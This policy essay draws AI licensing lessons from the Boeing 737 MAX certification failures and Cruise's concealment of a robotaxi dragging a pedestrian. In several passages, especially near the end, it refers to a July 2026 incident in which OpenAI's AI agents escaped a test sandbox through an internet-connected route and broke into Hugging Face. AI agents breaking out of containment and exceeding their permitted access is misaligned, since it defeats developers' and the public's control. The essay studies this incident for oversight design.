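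On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS forced the nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the power. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report didn't mention how they had regained control. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. As at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, a near miss had revealed the danger and the remedy, but the people who needed that information never got it.

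On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. The two accidents killed 346 passengers and crew.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Approval in advance is the highest of the six levels of outside control. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives judged on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the aircraft met FAA rules, while Boeing paid their salaries.

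The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do the work itself. Congress also favoured delegation. Less than a month before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

The arrangement failed badly with MCAS. In 2013 an authorised representative agreed with a plan to describe the system as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 another representative asked whether faulty sensor data could trigger MCAS and whether it might activate repeatedly. Colleagues did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also had simulator results in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay the pilot considered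 "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds.

In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason to play MCAS down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

The FAA first examined MCAS in detail in January 2019, nearly two years after it approved the aircraft. Democratic staff wrote the House Committee report, and its harsher judgements of Boeing's motives are debatable. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

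Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took this as proof that the rules were inadequate, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months. OpenAI's safety framework probably had the same weakness in July 2026. The 737 MAX also shows that self-governance can survive inside a licensing system. The FAA formally made the certification decision, but on MCAS it relied heavily on Boeing's judgement and on what Boeing chose to tell it.

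### Blaming the pilots and the repairs

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that reminded pilots of "existing procedures" for a tail stabilizer that moves on its own. The bulletin described what MCAS did but didn't name it, and the FAA removed the name from a draft of its emergency directive. Later that month, Boeing's response to the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report drew attention to Lion Air's repairs and to whether the pilots had cut power to the stabilizer's motor. This put the pilots in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

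Boeing's criticism of the maintenance had some merit. The sensor was faulty, and the FAA later closed the American firm that had rebuilt it. Indonesian investigators also found that photographs supposedly documenting the repair showed a different aircraft. But one bad sensor should not bring down an airliner. The pilots were also experienced, with records showing more than 5,100 hours on 737s for the captain and more than 4,200 for the first officer.

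The second crash made Boeing's explanation very hard to defend, because the same software had caused a different crew at a different airline to lose control. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before the flight, and experienced American pilots had praised the airline's training. The explanation also failed because Boeing did not control the evidence. Governments recover the flight recorders after a crash and publish what they find, whereas OpenAI held the records of its own accident.

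The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash but did not. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the uncorrected software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020.

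### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill, which Trump signed in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The act directly addressed what had gone wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must verify the company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates checks on a critical new feature. It must also approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and managers who interfere with them risk fines. The act also gave manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection.

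The act kept delegation, however. Boeing's employees still do much of the checking, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the company's authority for another three years. Congress also softened the act's requirement that new designs approved after December 2022 have a modern system for alerting pilots. When two versions of the 737 MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

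The FAA's review of one of those versions, the MAX-7, suggests that the agency has nevertheless become much stricter. The FAA (2026) approved the plane on 3 August after almost ten years of review. It did or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and on how pilots would respond, and it required changes to the flight-control software, the alerts and the engines' anti-ice system. A review of that length would be useless for frontier AI, where a model may be obsolete within a year, but most of the delay came from technical problems that Boeing had to solve.

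### The missing bolts and the return of delegation

Every new airliner needs its own airworthiness certificate, separate from the approval of its design, to confirm that it is safe to fly. Manufacturers normally issue these certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA took that authority away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems.

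In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day and then limited Boeing to building 38 of the jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

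The FAA was already issuing the certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft when the one with the missing bolts left the factory, so the government missed the defect too. Moving final approval from a company to the government does little if the official who signs can't see inside the panel. An AI regulator that approved models by reading the developer's test reports would have the same problem.

Boeing regained its authority in stages. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The next month the FAA let Boeing build more 737 MAX aircraft but said its oversight of production would not change, Fortune (2025) reported. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

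The FAA based this decision on eight months of inspections, which found similar production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. That is better evidence than a promise from Boeing, though both sides could have missed the same faults. The FAA can also now move inspectors to earlier stages of production, where they might see a missing bolt. The stronger safeguard is that the FAA can take the authority back without asking Congress, as it did in 2019 and 2022.

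### The collision in San Francisco

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The state had allowed companies to test and deploy driverless cars since April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In August 2023, a day after one of Cruise's taxis collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

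On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Almost immediately it moved off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with life-threatening injuries.

An engineering firm hired by Cruise worked out why the taxi had moved. Just before the impact, the taxi's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software lost track of where she was and classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the edge of the road after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane but did not detect this because of an error in its map.

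The engineers thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive driver would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's software was therefore to blame for dragging her, but probably not for hitting her.

### What Cruise told officials

An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with media reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. They planned to rely on a 45-second video to show officials the dragging, so nobody mentioned it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

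The California DMV's account is worse for Cruise. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed the department ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. Quinn Emanuel could not determine from Cruise's computers which version the DMV saw.

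Cruise has a much weaker defence for its written reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, requires a report within a day of such a crash, including what happened after the impact. Cruise had given the agency the full video that day, but it left the dragging out of both its first report and a second on 11 October. Cruise did not mention the dragging in a report until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, under which the company paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024.

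Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's leaders for poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that they had intentionally misled regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge, admitting that it had given NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes settle charges they might have beaten, but the admission still deserves more weight than the law firm's finding, because the firm's investigators worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also noted that the firm's report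 quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

### The suspension and GM's exit

The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. It relied on two grounds already in its regulations: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order took effect immediately, and Cruise could not delay it by requesting a hearing. Two days later, the company stopped its driverless cars in every city (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). In November, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

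Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. Its chief executive resigned that November, and the company soon cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM (2024) stopped funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention the collision. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Cruise had fallen behind partly by spending a year off the road.

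Cruise's competitors continued to operate. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and was expanding into more cities as GM pulled out, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. California had issued each company a separate permit, so it could stop one from operating without shutting down the industry.

California took two and a half years to rewrite its rules. Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a human safety driver and then without one before it can apply to carry the public. Each stage of testing requires at least 50,000 miles for an ordinary car, and the company must submit a safety case. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or area without fully suspending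 it. The rules also allowed driverless lorries, so the longer-term result was a larger industry under stricter regulation.

### How quickly a permit lets officials act

| Accident | What officials could do | When they stopped the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, October 2018 | Ground the aircraft | Not until after the second crash, four and a half months later |
| Ethiopian Airlines, March 2019 | Ground the aircraft | After 3 days |
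| Cruise, October 2023 | Suspend the permit | After 22 days |
| Alaska Airlines, January 2024 | Ground the aircraft | The next day |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No American agency could halt OpenAI's tests | Never; OpenAI paused some of its own work |

When a company already needs government permission, officials can act within days of an accident, without waiting for a legislature. The new laws took far longer in both industries. But officials must also be willing to act. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had an alarming forecast from its own analysts and the power to ground the 737 MAX, but did not ground it until more people had died.

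California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its taxis injured a pedestrian. OpenAI had no such permit to suspend. The state took four months to sue the company, and a lawsuit does not stop anything until a judge agrees. The EU could restrict OpenAI's products, but probably not the internal tests that caused the accident.

California's rules for driverless cars would be a better model for AI than drug approval in one respect, because a company needs a permit even to test an unfinished car on public roads. But it doesn't need one to test on a private track. OpenAI would have said that its sandbox was like a private track, and until the agents escaped, most officials would probably have agreed. A permit for AI would therefore have to cover internal tests of dangerous abilities, or at least any test on a system with a route to the internet. The second rule would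 have covered OpenAI's tests because of the connection through Artifactory, but only if OpenAI had recognised that connection as a risk and declared it.

### Whether concealment costs more than the accident

Cruise is the usual example of a cover-up that did more damage than the original accident. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound". Cruise had not caused the first impact, and a frank account on 3 October might have led to a software recall and a smaller fleet instead. The federal penalties came to $2 million, and GM reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with the pedestrian, according to ArcaMax, but losing the permit was far more expensive than either.

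However, we can't tell how much of that loss came from the concealment. The DMV also found the cars unsafe, and its rules allowed it to suspend the permit for that reason alone. Blaming bad communication also suited GM, because replacing executives is easier than fixing an unsafe car.

Boeing, by contrast, lost far more from the grounding, which cost it about $20 billion, than from deceiving its regulator. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Only $244 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest compensated airlines. But the two costs are hard to separate, because the concealment helped cause the crashes by keeping pilots ignorant of the system they were fighting.

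Concealment hurt Cruise because an official with power over its business found out. The dragging happened on a public street, with police at the scene, and several agencies could compare what Cruise had told them. An AI developer's accidents may leave no trace outside its own logs. If California is right that OpenAI disclosed too few of its incidents, the omissions had no consequences for the company until the state sued. OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face, however, gave California much of the evidence for its lawsuit.

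A permit would make concealment riskier for AI developers, but it would also give them more reason to conceal problems. Boeing played down MCAS partly because a full description would have brought closer scrutiny and more pilot training. OpenAI's voluntary account in August was unusually detailed, and a company that could lose its licence over such an account might publish much less. A licensing system for AI would therefore need to let regulators inspect records and require developers to report problems quickly, as driverless-car companies must.

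Officials would also have to be willing to revoke an important company's permit. California could suspend Cruise easily because Waymo was ready to carry its passengers. The FAA was slower to act against Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners. OpenAI has American competitors, as Cruise did, but a government that considers OpenAI essential to staying ahead of China might treat it more like Boeing.
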